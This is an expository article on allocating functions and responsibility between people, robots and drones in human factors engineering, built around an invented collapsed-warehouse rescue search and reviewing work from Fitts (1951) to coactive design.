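# Criteria for Allocating Responsibility Between People, Robots and Drones

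## What is divided when people and machines work together

Function allocation means deciding, during engineering design, which person or machine does each piece of work in a shared system. It belongs to human factors (or ergonomics), the study of how people work with equipment and how to design equipment and jobs to suit them. The question took its modern form in 1951, when Paul Fitts and colleagues, working on air traffic control, listed which tasks people do better than machines and which tasks machines do better.

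When robots and drones act partly on their own, people have to allocate responsibility as well as tasks. Allocating responsibility means deciding who must make sure that a piece of work is done properly, whoever performs it. Human factors researchers have treated this as something to design much less often than the allocation of tasks. Baber, Waterson and colleagues, in *Incorporating a ‘ladder of trust’ into dynamic Allocation of Function*, argue that allocation has to go beyond "who does what" and include ethics and cooperation within the team.

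### A search in a collapsed warehouse

In this invented example, part of a warehouse has collapsed and a rescue team is searching it for survivors. The team has a commander, one operator, two drones and a ground robot. One drone maps the building from above, the other carries a thermal camera, and the robot crawls under the rubble. When the commander declares an area clear, the searchers leave it and an excavator starts lifting the slabs, so a mistake at that moment can kill someone.

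An agent is any person or machine in the team that can act on its own, so this team has five agents. They are interdependent, meaning that one needs another's help, information or consent to do its part. For example, the robot steers by the map that the first drone makes. Five more terms describe what is divided among the agents.

| Term | Meaning | In the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Function | A piece of work the whole team must get done, described without saying who does it | Someone or something has to look for people under the fallen racks in the east bay. |
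| Ability | Having the skill, information, time and means to carry out an action | The robot fits through a gap 40 centimetres high and carries a lamp, a camera and a microphone. |
| Authority | Permission to take, stop or overrule an action | The operator may halt the robot at any moment without asking the commander. |
| Responsibility | A duty, set in advance, to bring about or prevent an outcome | Before the search starts, the commander tells the operator to make sure that no part of the east bay goes unsearched. |
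| Answerability | Being the one who must explain an outcome afterwards and may bear blame or liability for it | If a crew later finds a survivor in the east bay, the commander has to explain the mistake to an inquiry. |

Suppose the commander forgets to give the operator that instruction. The robot drives into the east bay and detours around a fallen rack, leaving a four-metre-long strip of floor unsearched. The operator could stop the robot and send it back, but is busy with a drone whose battery is failing. The robot reaches the end of its route and transmits "search complete". The commander declares the bay clear and calls in the excavator. If a person is lying in that strip, the commander answers for the result, although the robot performed the function and the operator had the authority to stop it.

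Part of what went wrong is that "complete" had two meanings. The robot's software reports "complete" when the robot reaches the last point on its route, but the commander takes it to mean that the robot has looked everywhere. Baber and colleagues simulated a small version of this problem with four agents in a maze, where a red square is a token to collect for one agent and a trap for others. A message about a red square is therefore of little use until someone translates it.

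*Function allocation for responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), an ergonomics conference paper, proposes that designers look for two kinds of moments in addition to allocating functions. At a decision point, an agent has a choice of actions, as the robot did at the fallen rack, where it could go round, push through, or stop and ask. At a responsibility point, an agent identifies the consequences of its decision. The warehouse search had a decision point but no responsibility point, because the robot's software did not record the strip as missed and the operator was looking elsewhere.

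### Why a list of who does what leaves a gap

The team's task list has the line "east bay, search under racks: ground robot". That line is correct throughout the story, whether or not the commander remembers to instruct the operator. It records who performs the function, but not who must check that the robot has covered the floor.

The software engineer Sommerville, in *Models for Responsibility Assignment*, calls a gap like this an unassigned responsibility. He writes that it is most common where designers consider only what normally happens, so no one knows who should handle an exception. A related failure is the uncommunicated responsibility, which is assigned on paper but unknown to the person in the role. A written plan that made the operator responsible for coverage would not have helped if the operator had never seen it.

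Checking is also work, and a task list leaves it out. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015) tried to measure this work in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*. They simulated three aircraft approaching Schiphol airport under one air traffic controller and sorted the work into eight blocks, such as speed control and managing abnormal situations. They combined five ways of dividing the execution of those blocks between the flight crews and the controller with five ways of dividing responsibility for the outcome, giving 25 allocations. (They use "authority" to mean that an agent is assigned to execute a task, which is closer to performing a function than to having permission to stop one.) Whenever one agent executed an action and another was responsible for it, the program added a monitoring action for the responsible agent.

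An agent's total load, meaning its own tasks plus its monitoring, depended more on how responsibility was allocated than on how tasks were. In the one run that the paper traces second by second, the controller had three bursts of heavy monitoring, beginning at 100, 180 and 480 seconds, and its total load peaked between 350 and 480 seconds. By contrast, the information that agents needed from each other just to do their tasks was greatest when the work was split about equally between air and ground, because an agent that does all the tasks doesn't need information from the others to do them.

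The program's rules made mismatches trigger monitoring, so the simulation could not test whether they do. The simulated agents also made no errors and watched every action, which no controller would do. The runs do give an estimate of where checking would be needed, and how much, if the responsible agent did it. In the warehouse, an operator made responsible for three machines has three machines to watch, even if the task list gives that operator almost nothing to do.

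IJtsma and Hargis (2026), in *A Graph-Based Conceptual Modeling Framework to Design for Human–Robot Coordination*, apply the idea to disaster robotics. They treat coordination as work in its own right, with its own resources, such as an operator's awareness of how much battery a robot has left. They describe each agent's relation to a function by whether it is capable of the action, has permission to take it, and is accountable for the outcome. A table built this way has a column for each attribute, instead of the single column in an ordinary task list. An empty cell in the accountability column would have exposed the trouble in the east bay before the robot moved.

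### Duty beforehand, explanation afterwards

"The operator is responsible for the east bay" can be an instruction before a shift or an accusation after it. Philosophers call the duty to do something forward-looking responsibility, and accountability for what happened backward-looking responsibility. The distinction matters in design because different people may hold each kind, and different arrangements support each.

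*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with robot swarms in crisis management, pairs each role's duties with ways of holding people accountable for them. Operators must monitor the swarm, interpret its outputs and decide when to step in, and they are held accountable through mission logs, records of interventions and after-action reviews. Engineers who design the interface must make it convey uncertainty faithfully, and they are held accountable through design reviews, tests and technical audits. An organisation that supplied only the logs could reconstruct a failure in detail, but it would not have given anyone the duty to prevent it.

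Sommerville makes a similar distinction using different terms. Causal responsibility is responsibility for making something happen or for avoiding some undesirable state. Consequential responsibility concerns who gets the blame or credit. A machine can hold causal responsibility, but only a person, role or organisation can hold consequential responsibility. Someone who delegates a job keeps the consequential responsibility for it, so a commander who sends in a robot must still answer for the search.

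He also breaks a responsibility into parts that a team can write down. In the east bay, the goal is that nobody alive remains when the excavator starts. The process is the aisle-by-aisle search. The evidence would be the robot's track laid over the drone's map, and the recorded video. Without that evidence, investigators could not judge whether whoever held the duty had fulfilled it.

Answering for an outcome is also different from being at fault for it. According to Sommerville, a person who followed the procedures but failed because of some outside cause is not to blame, though whoever designed or approved the procedures may be. The commander would still have to appear before the inquiry and explain what happened.

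Baber and colleagues disagree with him about the machines. They hold that if a person comes to rely too much on automated teammates and grows less attentive, the whole collective shares both the failure of the mission and the accountability for it. They are surely right that the operator's lapse has causes outside the operator. It is harder to see what a drone's share of accountability would consist of. Its logs can help explain an outcome, but an inquiry cannot reprimand it, and any compensation would come from its owner or maker.

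Many authors use "responsibility" to mean both the duty to do something and the later accountability for the outcome. Ijtsma and colleagues combine the two when they define it as the designation of accountability for an outcome in an organisational, regulatory and legal sense. A claim that "the controller keeps responsibility" may therefore describe what the controller is supposed to do, who will be held accountable, or both.

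### Levels of automation

Automation, in the definition given by the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's human factors standard, is a device or system accomplishing on its own a function that a human formerly carried out. Between a person doing everything and a machine doing everything lie intermediate steps, and each step is a level of automation. One function of the thermal drone, telling whether a warm spot is a person, could sit at any of these four:

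1. The drone sends raw thermal video, and the operator looks for people in it.
2. Software outlines every warm spot, and the operator judges each one.
3. Software labels each spot "person" or "not a person" and files the label unless the operator overrules it within thirty seconds.
4. Software labels and files every spot, and the operator sees only the finished map.

Researchers often divide the work more finely. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on an interface for supervising drone fleets, describes the common classification as having four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. The thermal drone acquires the information at all four levels listed above. Software does part of the analysis at level 2, makes the decision subject to a veto at level 3, and makes it alone at level 4. People dig for the person at every level.

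Changing the level of automation changes who performs which tasks, but not who has the duty. At all four levels, the operator may have the duty to miss nobody, but each successive level leaves the operator less able to fulfil it. At level 3, the operator has full authority to overrule the machine, but if twelve warm spots appear per minute, the operator has an average of five seconds for each, however long the veto window is.

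*FleetScape* also names two hazards of changing between levels. One is the out-of-the-loop problem, in which a person who has been less engaged steps in too late. The other is mode error, in which the system behaves contrary to the operator's expectations. An operator who believes the drone is at level 2 will assume that an unjudged spot stays open, but if the drone is at level 3, the system files the spot as "not a person" after half a minute.

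### From principles to criteria

A team planning the search needs some way to choose between possible assignments. A criterion is a test or question whose answer counts for or against a proposed assignment. It sits between a principle, which states what matters in general, and a procedure, which tells people what to do once somebody has made the assignment. The same concern can take all three forms:

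- As a principle, from *Crisis Governance at the Joints*: responsibility should be commensurate with actual ability and authority.
- As a criterion: can the operator see, while the robot is still in the bay, which parts it has not searched?
- As a procedure: before reporting the bay searched, the operator compares the robot's track with the drone's map and sends the robot back to any gap.

Hardly anyone would object to the principle, so it rarely rules out a particular plan. The procedure is precise, but it assumes that the operator is the right person to do the checking. An assignment can fail the criterion, and then the planners have to change the display, the assignment or the size of the job. Failing one criterion need not be decisive, since another may favour the same assignment.

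*Function allocation myths process and emerging methods* starts any allocation process by asking whether complete automation is mandatory, for instance for safety reasons, and whether it is achievable. If either answer is no, designers have to divide the work among people and machines. These tests are usable, but they only address who performs the work. If a warehouse search passed both and ran without an operator, somebody would still need to be responsible for making sure it had found everyone.

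Researchers differ on which criteria should carry the most weight, and their answers fall into four views:

- Give each function to whichever side performs it better, the comparison from which most allocation methods start before they consider cost, regulations and workers' health and safety, according to *Function Allocation for Humans and Automation in the Context of Team Dynamics*.
- Match each agent's responsibility to its ability, its authority and the support it gets, and do so deliberately and early in design, when *Requirements for effective function allocation* (2014) would have designers settle the allocation of functions.
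- Place responsibility across the whole organisation, including those who commission, sponsor, design, implement and use the system, the people whom *Function allocation in complex systems* wants involved in allocation, with help from methods such as cognitive work analysis, which describes a work system by its purposes, values, functions, equipment and roles.
- Keep a named person answerable for what the machines do, the concern behind meaningful human control, the requirement that a machine's behaviour answer to human reasons and be traceable to a person who understands it.

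Deciding who is responsible for declaring an area of the warehouse clear of survivors involves all four. The robot's software can calculate how much of the floor its camera has covered. The operator has watched some of the video and knows which machine was not working properly. Only the commander can send in the excavator. The company that built the thermal detector may be the only party that knows how often it misses a person lying still under dust.

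## Giving each function to whichever side performs it better

In the oldest of the four views, designers list the functions in a job, find out how well a person and a machine would do each one, and assign it to whichever does it better. Whoever performs a function is also responsible for getting it right.

If a robot finds buried people more often than a searcher with a torch does, giving the job to the searcher means more deaths, whatever other merits that arrangement has. Designers who disagree about an assignment can settle the matter with a trial. Making whoever performs a function responsible for it also avoids the monitoring that Ijtsma and colleagues counted in their Schiphol simulation. The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society describes a similar approach in engineering psychology, where practitioners work backwards from a system's goal and predict whether automation or people would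 meet each subgoal "more reliably and economically".

### What air traffic control needed in 1951

*Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, 1951) set out the classic form of this view. It presented the research plan that Fitts and nine other psychologists had drawn up for the US Air Navigation Development Board, which was preparing a new control system.

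The runway was the bottleneck. Controllers kept arriving aircraft waiting in stacks, one above another, and usually moved only one aircraft at a time from one layer to the next. Delays occasionally reached several hours. Pilots on the Berlin Airlift had taken off three or four minutes apart and then failed to keep that spacing along the air corridors, which limited how many aircraft could fly. More machinery looked like a remedy, but the planners had to decide how much of the work to hand over. Fitts and his co-authors described four possible systems:

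1. Machines control the traffic, and people only build and maintain them.
2. Machines control the traffic while people monitor them and take over in an emergency.
3. Semi-automatic machines do most of the work, and people perform certain critical functions.
4. People do most of the critical tasks, with better displays, computers and communication links.

To choose among these, the board needed to know what each side was good at. The psychologists answered with two lists, slightly shortened here. Entries in the same row do not correspond to each other.

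| People surpass the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpass people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly to control signals, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Performing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly and then erasing all of it |
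| Storing very large amounts of information for long periods and recalling the relevant facts when needed | Reasoning deductively, from rules to conclusions, which includes computing |
| Reasoning inductively, from cases to a general rule | Handling highly complex operations, meaning many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

People later nicknamed this the MABA-MABA list, from "Men Are Better At" and "Machines Are Better At". Some of its entries rest on measurements. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then let them see either their instruments or the ground and told them to level the aircraft. The pilots took an average of 1.55 seconds to start moving the controls when they used instruments and 1.35 seconds when they looked outside. An autopilot would have responded much faster. Fitts and his co-authors admitted that other entries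 were little better than informed opinion.

They also wrote that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. Several entries are now out of date, most obviously the one about storing large amounts of information for long periods. Giving each function to whichever side performs it better therefore requires a designer to repeat the comparison with today's machines.

### Machines that watch people

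Fitts and his co-authors advised great caution about the second of the four systems, in which people monitor machines. People who have little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and a monitor who has lost track of the traffic cannot make good decisions when the equipment fails. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the project, warned in his foreword that readers might question this conclusion, but he thought experiments could settle the question.

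The psychologists proposed instead that machines should monitor people. They wanted equipment that would make it impossible for anyone, on the ground or in the air, to break a basic safety rule such as the one against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Their precedent was the railways, where people were responsible for keeping traffic moving and automatic equipment was primarily responsible for preventing collisions.

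The chapter typically uses "responsible" in this way. Its central part is headed "Division of Responsibility Between Men and Machines", but it is almost entirely about who should do which work. Fitts and his co-authors had no separate step for deciding who holds the duty, because in their approach whoever is given the task also gets the duty.

### Choosing a level for each stage

With the 1951 list, a designer tends to give a whole function to one side or the other. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) let the designer choose a level of automation separately for each of the four stages, from acquiring information to acting on a decision. For example, a machine can do nearly all of the analysis while people make the decisions.

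The first choice of levels is provisional. The designer next asks what it would do to the person working with the machine, in four respects:

- Mental workload, or how much the person has to keep up with.
- Situation awareness, or how well the person knows what is going on.
- Complacency, which is the habit of trusting the machine without checking it.
- Skill degradation, the loss of an ability that the person no longer practises.

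The designer revises any level of automation that does badly on these criteria. If the level passes, the designer considers how reliable the automation is, how much harm a wrong decision or action would do, and how easily the parts of the system fit together.

For the thermal drone in the warehouse, a designer might start with high automation at every stage, so that the drone flies its own route and software labels and files every warm spot. This reduces the operator's workload, but the operator also stops knowing where the warm spots are, accepts the labels without checking them after a few uneventful searches, and after a year can no longer read a thermal image well. The software sometimes misses a person lying still under dust, and that mistake can be fatal. The designer would probably keep the flight and the outlining of warm spots automatic and have the operator judge each spot. This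 raises the workload again, so the plan may need a slower drone or a second operator.

For Fitts and his co-authors, "better" meant comparing a person with a machine, while Parasuraman and colleagues look at how the person performs with the machine in place. Their model still has no test for who is responsible for a function. It can lead a designer to have the operator judge every warm spot the drone detects, yet leave nobody responsible for those it never flew over.

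### A test with a robot arm

Designers have used Fitts's division for decades, but few studies have tested it directly in work where a person and a robot hold the same tool. *Fitts' List Revisited* (Mol, Prendergast and colleagues, 2025), which appeared in the January 2026 issue of *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, is one such study. The task imitated blending, the grinding away of surface damage on something like an aircraft fan blade. Blending involves steering the tool to the right place and pressing it down. According to the list, the person should steer, because steering takes perception and judgement, and the machine should press, because it can apply a steady force.

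Twenty-six people (22 men and 4 women, aged 22 to 42) tried all four ways of dividing the two parts, in an order that the experimenters varied to balance out practice. They had two minutes to get used to each arrangement and then did five trials with it. In each trial, they used a tool mounted on a robot arm to remove three black rectangles, representing damage, from a horizontal screen. Pressing harder removed the damage faster, up to a limit of 40 newtons, roughly the weight of four kilograms. Pressing where no damage remained created new damage, which the experimenters called overblending and scored at up to 100 points per pixel. When the robot did both parts, the experimenters made it stray off the damaged area at fixed moments, and the participant had to press a button to stop it.

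The table gives the median for each arrangement. Participants rated their frustration from 0 to 100 and their autonomy from 1 to 21.

| Arrangement | Time (seconds) | Overblending (points) | Frustration | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person steers and presses | 110.0 | 0 | 24 | 20.5 |
| Person steers, robot presses | 112.9 | 21 | 29 | 18.5 |
| Robot steers, person presses | 109.3 | 12,368 | 66 | 6.5 |
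| Robot does both, person supervises | 90.7 | 5,269 | 10 | 4.5 |

Fitts's division did better in the comparison Mol and colleagues set out to make. Participants overblended less when they steered and the robot pressed than when the roles were reversed (p = 0.04, just under the usual threshold of 0.05). They were also less frustrated and rated the system more useful, at 1.04 against −0.01 on a scale from −2 to 2. The two arrangements took about the same time.

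Other comparisons in the same data support the list less. Neither way of sharing the task was faster or more accurate than a person working alone, although people found Fitts's division less tiring than manual work and rated it more useful. In the second and fourth rows the robot does the pressing, so the main difference between them is who steers. The task took about 22 seconds less when the robot steered, which means the robot was faster at the part that the list gives to the person.

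That result calls for caution because the experimenters had programmed the robot with the position of the damage, so it never had to find any, and had tuned it to work near the limit of what a person could physically achieve. Mol and colleagues also write that the robot overblended least when it did both parts, but this does not match their own medians. The robot's deliberate errors account for at least some of the 5,269 points. The safest conclusion is that people do badly when a machine sets the path and they supply the force, which is a narrower claim than that the list holds.

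The sessions were short, the surface was a screen, and the autonomy questionnaire was new and not fully validated. It covered autonomy, competence, usefulness and engagement. Nobody asked the participants who they thought was responsible for a spoiled surface. That would have been a good question in the supervised arrangement, where the robot did the damage and the person held the button.

### Comparing things that work together

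In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that people and machines complement each other, so designers should not ask which is better, any more than they would ask whether a driver is better than a car. Comparing them also favours the machine. The engineer has to describe the function in terms that apply to both, such as speed, force or errors per hour, and sooner or later somebody will build a machine that does better on those terms. The comparison leaves out whatever the person contributed that the engineer couldn't express in those terms.

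In the collapsed warehouse, the robot's microphone might pick up faint knocking that no one outside the rubble could hear, and the operator might recognise it as deliberate because it comes in groups of three. Tests of each ability would favour the robot for hearing and the operator for interpretation, but neither would find the survivor alone.

According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), human engineering tried from the beginning to make people perform more reliably, like the machines engineers compared them to. Thomas Gordon, one of the 1951 group's own reviewers, had similarly warned against relying only on a "machine" model of human behaviour.

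### The work that automation creates

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, object to a different assumption, that a machine can take over one piece of work without changing the rest. They call methods that rely on this assumption substitution-based. In their view, the real effects of automation are qualitative, because it transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. For example, an operator who used to search thermal video for people now has to learn which shapes the software mislabels, notice when it has stopped working properly, and decide when to overrule it. These tasks were not on the original list, so nobody compared whether people or machines would do them better.

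Fitts and his co-authors had seen a small case of this in US air traffic centres, where new flight-tracking boards moved information without automating anyone's task. In most centres, the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. Assistants could therefore give less help, and they stopped learning the controller's job by watching it. The authorities faced the prospect of opening special schools to replace that training.

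*Allocation of Function to Humans and Automation and the Transfer of Control* (Merat and Louw, 2020) describes an experiment in which drivers made two simulated trips in a car that drove itself. On one trip, they only had to watch the road and read words on roadside signs. On the other, they read the signs and also did a visual search task on a screen near the gear shift. The automation failed without warning on both trips, and drivers took longer to regain control and left their lane more often when they had the extra task. Because the same people made both trips, testing their driving skill beforehand would not have revealed this difference in their ability to take over. The experiment had no manual trip for comparison, however, so it shows the effect of dividing a supervisor's attention rather than the effect of automation itself.

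Dekker and Woods conclude that designers should stop refining lists and ask how to make people and machines "get along together". That is good advice for designing a display or a warning, but it is less help to a commander who must choose which of five agents to send in to search a bay.

### Ability as a necessary condition

The best reply to these objections is to concede that being better at a function does not settle who should have it, but to maintain that an agent that cannot perform the function should not get it. Merat and Louw list Jordan, Dekker and Woods among many critics of fixed lists, which also ignore the setting in which people work. Merat and Louw still treat matching functions to agents as one important factor, along with how many functions each agent has and how often and in what order they are assigned. They also hold that authority to take over a function should be closely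 tied to capability.

Baber and colleagues apply the condition in a maze simulation by scoring each agent on each function, from 3 for an agent that can do it without help to 0 for one that cannot do it at all. Only the agent that collects tokens scores above 0 for gathering them, so the other three are ruled out before anyone considers trust, ethics or team goals. They also count availability as part of capability, meaning whether the agent is in the right place and not already busy. In the warehouse, an operator who is excellent at reading thermal images would not meet the condition while dealing with a drone that has a failing battery.

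This version avoids Jordan's objection because it doesn't compare people with machines. It only requires that each agent, with whatever help it gets, can do its part. To meet Dekker and Woods's objection as well, designers have to check that ability in the job as it will be after the change, including the new tasks and the effect of the arrangement on the person's attention. Testing the person or the machine alone can mislead, as the driving experiment suggests.

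The remaining condition only rules agents out, and often it rules out few. When several agents pass, it does not rank them. Passing also does not give an agent the authority and support that a workable duty needs, or show whether the assignment should change once the search is under way.

### Who declares the east bay clear

On this view, the declaration should be divided into separate functions. Measuring how much floor the robot's camera has covered is routine computation, so it goes to software. Sensing heat goes to the thermal camera, since people cannot see heat. Judging whether a half-buried shape is a person goes to the operator, at least until tests show that software does it better.

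Somebody then has to combine these results and say "clear". For dividing decisions among people, Fitts and his co-authors recommended that the best-informed person should normally decide, close to where the information originates. That points to the operator rather than the commander, who has only heard the reports. They also preferred to have machines monitor people, which supports adding a lock that keeps the excavator from starting while the coverage map still has a gap. Such a lock would have stopped the excavator because of the four-metre strip.

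If tests showed that software combined the evidence more accurately than any operator, this view would give the software both the task of declaring the bay clear and the duty that goes with it. The software would then hold a duty for which it could not be held accountable. Even with today's division of tasks, comparing abilities does not settle who decides how large a gap the lock tolerates, who may override it when a survivor is heard knocking in the next bay, or who must make sure that the thermal detector has been tested on people lying still.

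## Matching responsibility to ability, authority and support

Even an operator who reads thermal images better than any software will fail to protect a survivor if only the commander may hold back the excavator, or if the drone's pictures arrive a minute late. Cognitive engineering is a branch of human factors that designs equipment and jobs around the thinking the work demands. Its researchers accept an assignment only if the person or machine given it can do the work, has permission to do it and gets what it needs from teammates.

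Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett give the fullest list of conditions in *Requirements for effective function allocation*. They set out five requirements that every allocation should meet, rather than looking for the best possible one, because they doubt that any single allocation suits every kind of operation. They drew the requirements from published research and from problems found in real operations, many of them on airliners' flight decks.

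### Five requirements for any allocation

Each function has to go to an agent that can perform it. Feigh and Pritchett add that designers apply this ability condition unevenly. When designers give a function to a person, they also consider whether the person can take responsibility for the outcome, but with a machine they often check only that it can carry out the function in the conditions they expect. In the warehouse, the robot might pass its test on a clear concrete floor and then meet a fallen rack, which is common in a collapsed building. The problem gets worse when designers automate whatever the technology allows and leave the rest to people, a strategy known as leftover allocation. The machine then does the routine work but stops working in unusual conditions, when the person most needs help.

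An agent must also be able to manage all its functions at the same time. A fire station needs enough crew for a fire, although most of the crew has little to do on an average day. On an airliner, automation lowers the pilots' average workload, but a sudden change of route can require them to reprogram the flight computer, answer the controller and find the right charts all at once. In the warehouse, the operator can judge warm spots, land a drone with a failing battery and redirect the robot, but cannot do all three in the same minute. During quiet stretches between such peaks, people monitoring the system become inattentive, as Fitts and his co-authors warned.

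The mix of functions matters as well as the amount. Two functions that use the same information can take little more effort than one, and removing a function may save little effort if the person still has to gather the same information for another. Feigh and Pritchett therefore want each agent to have a coherent role, in which the functions share information and serve a goal that the agent can see. An operator who handles everything that happens under the racks has such a role, but one who reads thermal images, charges batteries and orders trucks does not, even if both work the same hours.

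Dividing work among people and machines creates coordination work, which the team must also be able to do. Feigh and Pritchett call this "teamwork" and the work that serves the mission "taskwork". Teamwork includes talking, waiting for one another, and operating the controls through which people and machines communicate. Each way of dividing the same taskwork requires different teamwork, so a designer has to add the teamwork to each agent's load and recheck the total. Machines often do teamwork poorly because they cannot sense whether a person is busy. For example, a robot that asks for advice at every obstacle might be helpful during a quiet search but a nuisance when the operator is trying to save a drone.

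The allocation also has to fit how the work unfolds over time. Suppose a pilot controls an aircraft's pitch by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Pitch and speed affect each other physically, so each throttle change can force the pilot to correct the pitch, even though the two functions look separate. Something similar would happen in the warehouse if the mapping drone's rotors blew dust over the robot's camera. Feigh and Pritchett also warn against prescribing people's actions so tightly that they cannot adapt. People tend to respond by working around the automation or switching it off.

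Finally, designers should allocate responsibility deliberately, before anyone builds the machines and their displays. If they find a serious flaw later, the organisation may decide that a redesign costs too much and try to cover the flaw with procedures and training. For example, if the rescue service has already bought a robot that transmits "search complete" at the end of its route, the cheap remedy is another line on the operator's checklist, which adds a task to the busiest job in the team. If the service had specified the software before buying the robot, it could have required the robot to report every gap in its search.

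None of the five requirements covers permission to stop or overrule an action, so a planner who uses the list has to check that separately.

### When one agent acts and another is responsible

Feigh and Pritchett, like the Schiphol study, use "authority" to mean the job of carrying out a function and "responsibility" to mean accountability for its outcome. An authority-responsibility mismatch arises when one agent has authority for a function and another has responsibility for it, as when the autopilot controls an aircraft's descent but the pilot is responsible for it.

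A person who cannot follow what the machine is doing has to trust it without a sound basis for deciding how much. David Woods called this a double bind in 1985. Some people then trust the machine too much and others too little. When either leads to an accident, investigators may call it human error, although the problem began with how responsibility was allocated.

A mismatch in this sense differs from a lack of permission. The operator who is responsible for the robot's coverage and can halt the robot at any time has a mismatch, but can act on any problem found through monitoring. A safety officer who is responsible for the excavator but is not allowed to stop it is in a worse position, because watching it more closely would not help.

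Pritchett, Kim and Feigh (2014), in *Measuring human-automation function allocation*, proposed measures for eight kinds of trouble with an allocation. One of the eight is mismatch, and the others include workload, incoherent roles, interruptions and poor performance of the mission. Designers can measure mismatch in two ways:

- From the plan alone, they count the functions that one agent performs and another is responsible for, and list the monitoring tasks that these create.
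- From a simulation, they count how often the responsible agent has to do those monitoring tasks and add up the time they take.

Eric Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Tech report to NASA on work done between 2006 and 2010, applied the same eight measures to an airliner's descent and approach. The researchers simulated 360 flights under four divisions of work between the pilot and the automation. The table gives three of the results. A function is undivided if one agent performs all of it, and the interruptions counted are those that reached the pilot during a procedure such as a checklist.

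| Division of work | Mismatched functions | Undivided functions | Interruptions per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly automated | 3 | 67% | 0.18 |
| Mostly automated | 2 | 71% | 0.22 |
| Mixed | 1 | 67% | 0.99 |
| Mostly manual | 0 | 76% | 1.03 |

The three mismatches in the highly automated cockpit involved following the planned descent path, keeping track of waypoints, and receiving instructions from air traffic control. For example, the automation received each instruction, but the pilot had to confirm it. As the pilot took over more of the work, the mismatches disappeared, but the automation interrupted the pilot about five times as often, partly because the aircraft kept less closely to its planned speed, which set off a warning.

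The counts depend on who is assumed to be responsible. Johnson's team treated the autopilot as responsible for heading, airspeed and vertical speed because regulators had certified it for those basic tasks. If the pilot is responsible instead, each of the four counts rises by three. The ranking stays the same, but no division is free of mismatches. A planner could just as easily lower a count by declaring a machine responsible, without changing anything that happens in flight.

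A single mismatch can require a lot of monitoring or very little. In the Schiphol run that Ijtsma and colleagues traced second by second, speed control was the only mismatched block of work in the plan. The flight crews carried it out, but the controller was responsible for it. This mismatch produced all three bursts of heavy monitoring.

People may not do the monitoring. In the Georgia Tech simulation, the pilot dropped the extra monitoring when the number of tasks reached a set limit, and also when flying in a mode that represented reacting to events with little planning. The researchers programmed this behavior, so the runs are not evidence about real pilots. They do show how a plan that looks safe because someone is responsible for checking can lose that check when the person is busiest.

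### Counting mismatches in the warehouse

Suppose the commander remembers to make the operator responsible for searching the east bay. The table compares a plan in which the machines do most of the search with one in which the operator steers the robot by remote control and judges the warm spots.

| Function | Who is responsible | Machines search | Operator steers and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map the bay | Operator | Mapping drone (mismatch) | Mapping drone (mismatch) |
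| Steer the robot under the racks | Operator | Robot (mismatch) | Operator |
| Scan for heat | Operator | Thermal drone (mismatch) | Thermal drone (mismatch) |
| Judge whether a warm spot is a person | Operator | Thermal drone's software (mismatch) | Operator |
| Check the robot's track for gaps | Operator | Operator | Operator |
| Declare the bay clear | Commander | Commander | Commander |
| Total mismatches | | 4 | 2 |

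The second plan halves the mismatches, but the operator now has to steer, judge and check at the same time. Checking the track for gaps is the easiest task to postpone, because skipping it causes no visible problem. The second plan could therefore be the one that misses the four-metre strip.

The last row has no mismatch in either plan, since the commander makes the declaration and is responsible for it. But the commander bases it on information from the other four agents. If they send only "search complete", the commander is able and permitted to declare the bay clear but lacks the information to do it well. To find such problems, designers have to look at what each agent needs from the others.

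### Coactive design

*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for doing so. It starts from the idea that teammates depend on each other in two ways. A "hard" dependency is essential to the job, as when a robot needs help with a load too heavy for it. A "soft" dependency is optional but useful, as when one person warns another to watch their step. Designers usually provide for the hard ones, but in the experience of Johnson and colleagues, handling the soft ones well often distinguishes great teams from good ones.

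The method has six steps, slightly simplified here:

1. Break the job into functions and smaller tasks, and list what each task requires in knowledge, skill, sensing, time or energy.
2. List the possible arrangements. Each has one performer and one or more teammates who might support the performer.
3. Rate the performer and each supporter on every task, using four colours.
4. Look for tasks where a supporter can supply something the performer lacks, make the performer more reliable, or save time.
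5. Decide which of these kinds of help the system will provide for, and work out what each agent must be able to observe, predict and direct.
6. Build the displays, controls and robot behaviours that make this possible, then check whether they have changed how the agents depend on each other elsewhere. If they have, go back to the earlier steps.

The colours have different meanings for performers and supporters.

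| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the task alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make the result more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of what the task needs, but not enough | Can supply what is missing, and the task depends on it |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A robot is observable if its teammates can see the relevant parts of its state and knowledge. It is predictable if they can rely on its actions when they plan their own, and directable if they can change what it does. All three also apply to people, so a robot may need to observe its human teammates. Designers should provide just enough of each to support the help they have chosen, because too much information can do as much harm as too little.

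The table uses invented ratings to apply the method to four tasks in the east bay, with the robot as performer and the operator as supporter.

| Task | Robot | Operator | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through a gap 40 centimetres high | Green | Red | Nothing from the operator, so the robot's driving has to be dependable |
| Choose the order of the aisles | Green | Green | The operator can see the planned order and change it |
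| Decide how to pass a fallen rack | Yellow | Yellow | The operator can see the rack, the robot always stops and asks before a detour, and the answer changes its route |
| Notice floor that the camera has missed | Orange | Orange | The operator can see the robot's track on the drone's map and send the robot back, and "complete" always means that no gap remains |

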